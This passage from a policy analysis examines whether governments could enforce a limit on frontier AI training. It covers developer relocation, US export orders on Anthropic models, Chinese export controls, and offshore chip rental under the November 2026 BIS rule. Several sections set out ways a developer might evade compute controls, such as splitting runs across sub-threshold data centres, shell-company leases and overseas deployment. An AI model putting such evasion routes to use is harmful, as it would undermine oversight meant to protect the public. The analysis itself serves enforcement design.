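Registering in Singapore gave Manus little protection. An analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by Chambers, reconstructs the commission's likely reasoning. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. Manus began in Beijing, and much the same team continued with the same product in Singapore. The commission referred to the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company, which let it disregard the Singapore registration. Its decision did not explain how strong a company's Chinese connections must be for the law to apply, so other companies can't tell whether they have cut enough of them.

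Physical control of people probably mattered more than the legal theory. China could not seize a company in Singapore, but the founders were in Beijing, within its reach, and several of the investors who had sold to Meta were Chinese. A developer whose founders never returned to China and whose funding came from outside it would be much harder to pressure.

Manus is weaker evidence about frontier developers because it never trained a frontier model. It built its product on open-source tools and outside models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, so it had no large training cluster to move or leave behind. The commission also reversed Manus's sale, not its earlier move to Singapore, and did not publicly order it to return to China or stop work. If Manus had been training a banned model in Singapore, reversing the sale would not by itself have ended the training run.

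China's response would also have been slow for that purpose. China issued the order four months after the sale, and Manus took about four more months to separate from Meta. In the four months before the order, 125,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could have completed a training run as large as Grok 4's.

Founders can also avoid the problem by starting abroad. 宋 contrasts Manus with Genspark, a rival with a Chinese founding team that has been headquartered in California from the beginning. Gordon expects the Manus decision to encourage others to do the same, because founders who stay in China lose access to American money and chips, while those who start there and then leave attract the attention of Chinese regulators. China may therefore lose some future developers while keeping its existing ones.

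### Whether an American developer could leave

In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argues that the president could stop a departure without asking Congress. Redwood considers a company that wants to escape the US government's leverage altogether, which would mean moving its chips, money, technology and staff out of the country. Moving its headquarters to Paris would not be enough if its servers stayed in Texas.

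Taking chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the president could forbid it under existing export rules. For money and technology, Redwood relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve such a transaction. A court ruling against President Trump's tariffs limited what the act allows, but Redwood thinks the ruling matters little here because tariffs are taxes, while a freeze is an outright restriction.

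A company could not leave in secret, because hundreds or thousands of people would have to know. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, while a frontier developer would need millions. By Epoch AI's median estimate, all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 came to about 40% of what OpenAI was using.

The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again. Redwood expects that it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Chipmakers that depend on American equipment and software could not safely sell to it, and it would lose its American investors and any bank that wanted to do business in the United States. If it illegally took its models along, a highly capable system that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious. That might lead to arrests, but the company could publish the weights first.

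One of several objections from readers of the essay was that a government that lets Nvidia sell chips to China, and lets American companies build data centres in the Middle East, may not be determined to keep AI at home. Redwood replies that chip exports bring profits and jobs to American companies, while the departure of a developer would take them away. A government can also stop chip exports later more easily than it can make a company come back.

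This answer works well for a sudden departure but less well for a gradual move. Redwood expects officials to resist gradual moves too, and cites a Biden administration rule that required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. But the government has since rescinded that rule, and in July 2026 it made it easier to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. A developer using 2 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 of them abroad, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two and a half months with only the chips abroad. Those chips would need foreign owners, since the US government could order an American owner to cut the developer off.

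Another reader pointed out that the location of today's chips will matter less in a few years than the location of the next ones, most of which will come from factories outside the United States. American rules on foreign-made goods reach many of those factories, but enforcing the rules would depend partly on Taiwan. A third objection was that a developer doesn't need its own data centre and could operate from Europe while renting American ones, but that would leave it as exposed to the US government as before.

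Some readers thought Redwood had made moving out of reach sound too easy, because the company would have nowhere suitable to go. They argued that any country rich enough to host a frontier developer already depends heavily on the United States, China or the European Union. Canada, for instance, could hardly withstand a halt in trade with the United States. Others answered that a company with a powerful enough system could make its new host more independent. But if the company had such a system before it left, the home government could seize its servers first.

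### Whether another country could attract one

Other governments have considered inviting a developer to move. In early 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March, according to DW, a digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats wrote to the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission, urging them to offer Anthropic a home.

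Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that such proposals wrongly treat a frontier developer as an ordinary software company, when most of its value depends on large computing clusters and the money to pay for them. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into use at one American project, while the European Union's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips in total. Leicht does not expect the EU's planned "gigafactories" to operate before 2028, a year later than the official target.

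Anthropic might also lose access to its American compute if it left the United States. Leicht thinks the government could easily extend export controls to cover remote access by the now-foreign company, and that officials who had already punished Anthropic over a contract dispute would probably do so.

The other obstacle was financial, because Anthropic was preparing to go public and wanted to do so before OpenAI. A move would have delayed the sale and meant listing on a smaller stock exchange. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so timing is no longer a concern, but it now has many more shareholders who could lose money if it left.

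Leicht even advises against inviting Anthropic to move, because American officials know it can't leave. An invitation would give it no bargaining power, and it would have to refuse publicly to avoid further retaliation.

These arguments are convincing about a company that wants to stay competitive, but a holdout may not need to compete. If the 57,000 European chips were about as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their rated speed, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight months. The chips are spread over several countries and have other users, so such a run would take a determined government. Leicht's comparison shows that Europe could not host Anthropic as it is now, but it doesn't rule out a smaller, slower Anthropic that could still exceed a fixed limit.

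Leicht would prefer American developers to move a sizeable minority of their compute and business to allied democracies, with the US government's agreement. Host countries could attract them with government contracts, investment from pension funds, lower taxes, faster permits and looser copyright rules. The hosts would gain some leverage, because they could shut down a data centre if its developer broke a contract.

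That plan could both help and hurt a coalition. Each new host country would add another government able to stop part of a developer's work, which helps if that government has joined the coalition. If it has not, the developer would already have chips, staff and official contacts in a country where it could continue.

### The June 2026 export order

One reader of Redwood's essay had objected that no export rule covered model weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how quickly it could impose one when it issued an order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

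According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order on 12 June barred foreigners, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, from using Fable 5 and a second model. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic thought the evidence described a minor weakness that other companies' models shared, but it complied by switching both models off.

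Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter that ended the dispute by withdrawing the licence requirement for both models. The withdrawal also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner already in the country.

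In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards.

The episode supports Redwood's claim that the president can act fast and without Congress. If officials can require a licence before a foreign employee uses a model in San Francisco, they can presumably require one before the company copies the weights to a server in Paris. But Anthropic complied at once, so the order did not test whether a court would uphold such a power or whether officials would notice a secret copy.

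The US controls also gave other countries a new reason to want their own developer. On 28 June, Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported that Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, had asked the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic to the European Union. Pröll conceded that people would doubt it could be done, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). The controls ended on 30 June, which removed the most urgent reason for the idea. Leicht told Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration hesitate.

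Rival developers used the interruption to attract customers. The day after the order, Z.ai in China released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. The order could plausibly explain their timing and advertising, but training a large model takes more than a day, so the developers must have started before it. The Brazilian model also depended on a Chinese one. The releases show that customers can switch to a foreign supplier much faster than a developer can move. Controlling one company's models is therefore less useful if comparable ones are available elsewhere.

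### China's controls on technology and staff

Regulators could use China's foreign-investment rules to reverse the sale of Manus, but those rules gave them no clear way to stop the company from first moving its technology to Singapore. A draft published on 16 October 2026 would help fill that gap by adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions among the 40 additions.

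*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind agents for uses such as defence. It could also restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, as well as smaller models with certain world-leading capabilities.

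According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft rules cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, which let foreign customers send requests to a model the developer runs. A Chinese developer could therefore keep serving foreign customers through an interface but would need permission to set up the same model in Singapore. Technology that is already public through open-source releases would be exempt, so the rules would do little about weights that anyone can download.

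The list is not final, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out. The draft would give China a power over technology much like the one the United States used in June, except that China would publish general categories beforehand.

China can also stop some people from leaving. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) describes a decree, in effect since 15 September 2026, that allows the commerce ministry and other authorities to restrict a citizen's travel if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security. The decree is not a general ban on AI researchers leaving, but it could cover many more people as China adds technologies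 to its export list, because each addition creates another rule that researchers could break.

The United States relies more on controlling what people take with them. Redwood concedes that its measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. Controls on foreign staff could drive some of them away. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and they conclude that the June order locked most engineers out of their own models. That probably overstates the number locked out, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. But an engineer who can't use the company's best model has an obvious reason to look for work elsewhere.

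### A few researchers or a whole firm

The value of a few departing researchers depends on how many chips their destination has. Suppose a country has *C* H100-equivalents and its training methods are *k* years behind the frontier. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *a* each year, researchers who close the gap raise the country's effective compute from *C* to *C* × *a*ᵏ.

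Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold each year, so two years of progress would let the same chips do nine times as much work. The 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States could then do the work of 711,000. If the newcomers could reproduce only one year's progress, the figure would be 237,000.

These figures are probably too high for a small group. Other developers learn some methods anyway from published papers and open models, and much of what a laboratory knows is in its code and records of failed experiments. Redwood doubts that the expertise people carry in their heads is enough to compete with American companies. Mistral, a French company founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, fits that view, since it makes its own models but is not among the eight capable developers. But it has also had far less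 money and compute than the leaders, so its position is weak evidence of how much its founders knew.

A firm that moved abroad would help its new host more than individual researchers would, because it would bring its code and weights as well as the same kind of people. But a firm's departure is easy to notice, and governments have strong powers to stop it. If fifty of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies resigned over a year and took jobs abroad, it might look like ordinary turnover. If losing a firm would do ten times as much damage as losing those fifty people but was a hundred times less likely, the expected damage from losing the researchers would be greater.

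The level of the limit also matters. To exceed a limit set near today's largest training runs, the fifty would need a host with a very large cluster, which most countries do not have. A thousand H100s would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations, and a small team might need little else that a firm could provide. Better methods would also let the team train a more capable model while staying under the ceiling.

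### A government that wants the firm to go

Redwood and Leicht both assume that the US government wants to keep its developers. If the government wanted a developer to leave, it could grant the export licences and not freeze the company's assets. The company would then keep its investors, bank accounts and chip orders, which would make it a far more capable holdout than one that left against the government's wishes.

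A government can be hostile to a company and still refuse to let it leave its jurisdiction. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from defence work, and a few months later the Commerce Department tightened its control over Anthropic's best models. The long American dispute with TikTok ended similarly. The government wanted the Chinese owner, ByteDance, out of the business but did not send the business abroad. American investors took a majority of a new joint venture in early 2026, and ByteDance kept less than 20%.

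A government that joined a coalition reluctantly might let a developer move to a non-member country, then report truthfully that nobody on its own territory was breaking the limit. The developer's investors would probably lobby for this, since they would lose a great deal if the developer shut down. Duties not to assist prohibited work abroad would forbid such a move, but the government that approved it would also be responsible for investigating it.

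Supplier states could refuse to sell the developer new chips after the move, but any chips it took with it would keep working. The draft treaty's presumption against selling chips to non-members would therefore also have to apply to a company that moves its own chips.

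## Whether renting chips abroad defeats the count

A developer that can't import chips can rent them in another country's data centre and use them over a network. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China. This offshore cloud access lets a developer choose a new host state for each training run, so a list of governments based on where developers train today could soon be out of date. But nearly all the chips for rent come from the same few supplier states, and in November 2026 the United States began to regulate who may rent them.

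### How a rented training run works

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants to use 20,000 H100s. A Singaporean company buys the chips, installs them in a data centre in Malaysia and leases them all to the developer. The engineers stay in Hangzhou, send their code and training data over a network, and monitor the training run. When it ends, they copy the weights back to Hangzhou. Even a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take only about six hours to download at one gigabit a second.

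Renting chips abroad brings none into China, and for years that was enough to keep such leases outside American export controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS, the US export-control office, issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 concluding that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. An export meant sending someone goods, software or technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of its computations.

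The rules depended on who owned the chips, because a licence requirement has applied to Chinese companies abroad since November 2023. In the example, the shipment to Malaysia would have needed a licence if the Hangzhou developer had bought the chips, but apparently not if the Singaporean company bought them and rented them out.

For about a year, even the rule on ownership was in doubt. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system. Companies began to ask whether the older requirement still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS said it did. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips exporters sent in the meantime.

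American officials already knew that Chinese companies were renting chips. When BIS relaxed its policy on selling H200s to China in January 2026, its rule in the Federal Register required exporters to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The same month, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as the easiest option for companies that can't import chips.

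In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) replies that the US government had chosen most of this system for good reasons. Selling to Malaysian data centres earned money for an American company and kept the chips out of China, where American officials would have had much less influence over their use.

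### Who could have stopped Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone can download the weights and check their size, but how Moonshot trained the model is much less certain. The White House said Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, while a separate report said the company had about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips from Alibaba.

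Examining the weights can't settle the matter, because they don't show which machines produced them. The White House may have had intelligence it could not publish, but it was hardly neutral, since the administration tightened the rules on such arrangements four months later. Its statement is best treated as an allegation. The reported figure of 20,000 chips is consistent with the allegation but does not confirm it. Moonshot could have used one cluster for its main training run and another for experiments, or Alibaba's chips could have been the ones in Thailand.

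Even if the figure is right, Moonshot's compute could fall anywhere in a wide range, because Nvidia's Hopper generation includes both the H100 and the H20, a version made for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H100's rated speed. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 20,000 H100s would take about two years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and the same number of H20s would take about 13 years. So either Kimi K3 used much less compute than Grok 4, or Moonshot had other chips.

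| Tie | State | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | China | Established |
| Staff | China, at least mainly | Well supported, since Moonshot is based in Beijing |
| Data centre | Thailand, perhaps with others | Alleged by the White House |
| Chip supply | United States for design, Taiwan for manufacture | Likely, since both accounts describe Nvidia chips |

China could have stopped the project with an order to Moonshot, wherever the chips were. If the White House is right, Thailand could also have stopped it by making the data centre cut off its tenant, but Thai officials would have had to know who the tenant was and what it was doing. The United States had its best chance before the chips were delivered. None of the three countries can do anything about the published weights now.

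It is also uncertain whether anyone broke American law. If a Chinese company owned the chips in Thailand, the exporter needed a licence to send them there. If a Thai company owned them and rented them to Moonshot, the 2009 opinion seems to have allowed the arrangement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the November rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements, so the US government may take a stricter view of those arrangements than the companies did.

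### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export chips, or to transfer them within or between foreign countries, if the sender knows that the chips will serve companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere abroad once they give such companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule doesn't make renting a chip an export.

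BIS wrote the rule to cover the obvious ways around it. It covers indirect access, so a customer can't avoid it by renting through a middleman. Operators must investigate who owns and controls their customers, and they can't protect themselves by not asking questions, because American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The rule also applies if the chips' use changes after import. If a Thai company imports chips for a local bank and later leases them to a Chinese developer, the lease needs a licence, even if the chips have changed hands since import.

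BIS will consider applications case by case, so it could let some Chinese developers keep renting. It would then learn who they were and roughly how much compute they used, which would be hard to learn from the chips' customs records.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. The grace period also gives customers time to finish what they are training. A developer with 161,000 rented H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, could repeat Grok 4's training run within the 90 days. With 20,000, it could do about an eighth of the run.

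Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users, are exempt. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which recommends videos to a huge audience on TikTok. The same chips can train language models, so the exemption's reliability depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is running.

A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft could therefore stock a data centre in Johor with these chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company there would need one. If this leads American companies to own more of the region's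 chips, the US government will have an easier job, because it can give orders to those companies directly.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Those countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements on chips or a lower status in the American export-control system. BIS could also put the foreign people and companies involved on its Entity List, a blacklist for exports. The threat of import restrictions could matter a lot to a country that sells heavily to the United States, even if it cares little about AI chips.

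### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the United States. A Chinese company in Hangzhou that rents the chip remotely probably falls outside the new requirement. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is meant to cover American data centres as well. It had not become law by early December, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if the Senate does not act before the new Congress begins in January 2027. This gap does little harm to a coalition that includes the United States, because the US government could pass a law covering data centres on its territory or inspect them.

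The rule applies only to customers of Chinese nationality, which is a more serious gap for a coalition. A French, Indian or Emirati developer could rent a million chips without being covered, although it might need a licence to bring new chips into one of the five named countries. The rule suits the US government's aim of slowing Chinese AI, but a coalition enforcing a limit would need a version that covered every customer above a certain size and required each to report what it was training.

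The rule also removes a category for AI model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had added to the American control list, as Morrison Foerster notes. The government can still control particular models by order, as it did with Anthropic's in June, but the new rule doesn't stop a Chinese developer from taking home a model it has trained abroad.

### How small the threshold is

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold of 12 million. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach it.

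OpenAI used more than 2,200 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The table shows how long a customer just under the threshold would need to complete training runs of various sizes if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which the draft treaty requires approval | 10^22 | 9 hours |
| Draft treaty's ceiling | 10^24 | 38 days |
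| South Korea's threshold for duties on developers | 10^26 | 10 years |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 52 years |

The threshold is therefore low enough to catch any plausible frontier run in a single data centre. A developer might try to divide the work among many operators. To repeat Grok 4's run in just under four months, it would need about 125,000 H100s, or 165 data centres each just under the threshold. The rule adds up the compute in linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as a unified whole. Even if each operator took the developer for an ordinary small customer, the developer would have to coordinate one training run across 165 sites, and slow connections between them would leave the chips idle much of the time.

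The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling of 10^24 operations, which a Chinese company could exceed in less than six weeks on chips it rented without a licence. A coalition that adopted that ceiling would need to lower the American threshold by a factor of a hundred or more, and the threshold would then cover many university departments and ordinary businesses.

Running a finished model is also easier to split up than training one. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of at least 35 H100s, so a data centre could run about 20 copies for Moonshot without reaching the threshold. The copies don't need to communicate, so they could be in different countries. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond in roughly this way, by training at home and running their models overseas.

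### Malaysia and its neighbours

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, says Malaysia has the most to lose from the new rule. He told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI compute in the region's existing and planned data centres, and that it would affect Thailand and Indonesia too. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박지은, 2026), a Korean news report that relays these comments, adds that the Malaysian government was already considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of high-performance chips. The government announced this on 12 November, four days before BIS released its rule.

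Such a law would fill a gap in Malaysia's controls. Since July 2025 the country has required a permit to send American AI chips abroad, but officials can't learn from those permits who is using the chips that stay. If the new law made operators report their largest customers, Malaysia could check on a training run that the United States only suspected. It is too early to know whether parliament will pass such a law, or whether the government mainly wants to show Washington that it is cooperating.

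Businesses reacted faster than governments. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis and the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reports that Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. This is an early figure from one firm, and some of the delayed projects may go ahead once operators have licences. Still, these reactions suggest that suppliers and lenders will often enforce an American rule before any host government decides how to respond.

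This also makes the region's governments less important to a coalition than one would expect from where the data centres are. A data-centre company that expects to need Nvidia's next generation of chips, and bank loans to pay for them, has strong reasons to turn away a prohibited customer even if its own government would allow the lease. But a company is freer to ignore American rules if it already has enough chips and has paid for them, or if its government is willing to support it should it lose access to new ones.

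### The Emirates

The United Arab Emirates could become that kind of host. In July 2026, four months before restricting chip exports to Southeast Asia, the United States stopped requiring individual licences for the Emirates' government and certain companies there. At the same time, BIS moved the country into a group of favoured export destinations. In return, the Emirates reaffirmed a commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in American infrastructure. BIS also cited the country's commitment to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology.

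The November rule seems to apply in the Emirates, because it covers data centres wherever they are. An Emirati operator would need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Moonshot or Alibaba, but not to rent it to developers from the Emirates or most other countries.

The planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could support about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. The US government can order American owners to cut off a tenant. If Emirati companies own most of the chips, though, it would have to rely on threats to stop future sales and repairs, and those threats work slowly against a stock that size.

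Of the countries that rent out compute, the Emirates therefore has the strongest case for being added to the list of governments whose participation a limit requires. This is because of the chips it may own in a few years, rather than what it rents out now. The United States can still affect how strong that case becomes by ending licence-free access before the campus is full.

### More governments, or a longer reach for one

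A developer that trains on chips rented abroad, like the invented company Larkmoor, depends on several governments, whereas a Chinese developer that trains on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia depends mainly on the Chinese government. Renting abroad therefore increases the number of governments that could stop a training run.

A developer that rents chips abroad can choose its host. Suppose that ten countries have a large enough data centre, and that each would independently turn away a banned training run with probability 0.7. The chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Persuading one of them to refuse for certain lowers the chance only to 96%. A coalition that relied on host states would need to persuade nearly all of them to refuse.

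The United States would do much better by acting through the supplier, because all ten hosts buy their chips from the same one. If it could find and stop a rented run with probability 0.8, whichever country the run was in, the developer's chance of success would fall from 97% to about 19%. These probabilities are invented, and the United States would probably find it harder to stop a run in some countries than in others. But they show why a rule on chip buyers everywhere can do more than separate agreements with hosts, even if each agreement is stricter.

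For a limit near today's frontier, renting chips abroad mostly extends the reach of the United States and adds few governments whose consent is essential. Malaysia and Thailand can make enforcement easier, but a large operator in either country would find it hard to defy the United States for long. The exceptions are host countries that own a large stock of chips and whose governments are prepared to give up new ones.

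The United States could weaken its influence over Chinese developers by using it. While Alibaba trains in Malaysia, the US government can threaten the company that owns the chips. If the November rule brings the training back to China, Alibaba will have less compute, but more of it will be on Chinese chips in China, where the United States has almost no influence. This would matter little to a coalition that included China, because the Chinese government could stop Alibaba in either place. But a coalition without China would have given up some of its influence over Alibaba in exchange for delaying the company's progress.

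### Hidden customers

All this assumes that the owner of the chips can tell who is using them. A developer could set up a company in a country that the rule doesn't list, hide who owns it and sign the lease in its name. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, so plenty of buyers have concealed where physical chips were going. A lease may be easier to hide than a shipment, because nothing has to pass through customs.

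A large lease is still hard to hide, mainly because it costs so much. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100, repeating Grok 4's training run would cost about $700 million. A new company with no products and no obvious source of money would have to explain such a contract to the operator, and probably to the operator's bank. The operator would also see more than a hundred thousand chips working together at a steady load for months, which is typical of a large training run.

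A training run at the draft treaty's ceiling would cost about $1.4 million at the same rent. Thousands of ordinary customers spend that much on computing, and a small company could plausibly claim to be training a model for hospitals or banks. To detect such a run, operators would have to inspect what their customers were running, or governments would have to require hardware that reported it. Many customers would object, because their code and data are often trade secrets. The draft treaty would have inspectors monitor every declared site, but a host that refused to join would let in neither the inspectors nor the reporting hardware.

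### Chips from other suppliers

The American rule would be much weaker if a host could buy good chips elsewhere. Few are available for now because Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad. The November rule also makes it harder for designers in the named countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Those factories must presume that such a chip is meant for a data centre and needs a licence, and the rule leaves fewer ways to show otherwise. A new chip designer in Singapore would therefore have trouble using TSMC to get around the restrictions on Nvidia.

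If Huawei has chips to spare by around 2030, the operator of a Malaysian data centre filled with them could rent to anyone without fear of losing its supply from Nvidia. China would then have the leverage over the operator that the United States has now. A coalition led by both countries could require Nvidia and Huawei to apply the same conditions to their customers. A coalition without China would have to negotiate with Malaysia, Thailand, the Emirates and every other country where Huawei was willing to sell.

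## Whether the governments on the list would agree

Neither the United States nor China supports a limit on frontier training today. In 2026 they agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither promised to stop or slow anything. The smaller supplier states would probably follow if the two agreed to a limit, though Taiwan would have strong reasons to object.

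### The talks of 2026

The current talks began in May, when President Trump visited Beijing. The two presidents agreed there that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Next Web reports that AI guardrails and sales of Nvidia's H200 chip were on the same agenda.

Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) records that on the day of his next summit with Xi Jinping, in Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. That was at best half of China's position, since The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

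The U.S.-China summit set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for warning of AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would count. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

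The two governments don't even use the same name for the dialogue. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". The American name is misleading because the dialogue covers AI in general, not only the far more capable systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

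Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the issue for the United States, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that their interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan includes no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

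The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. That rule would not stop an army from training the largest model in the world. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, in the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024, but it was not a formal agreement, according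 to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

Brookings still sees value in a dialogue that is not a negotiation. Each government would explain how it identifies and reduces particular risks, and shared understandings might follow. If the dialogue persuaded both governments that losing control of AI would be a disaster for them, they would be closer to the trust dilemma that Roussel and colleagues describe, in which each is willing to pause if the other does. Each would still need a way to check that the other had paused.

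### What each government would lose

No government has published its terms for joining a limit, so the demands in this table are guesses based on each one's position.

| Government | Main losses | What it could demand | Could it refuse a larger partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its lead, and profits that investors expect from AI | Inspections in China, Chinese action against smuggling | It has none |
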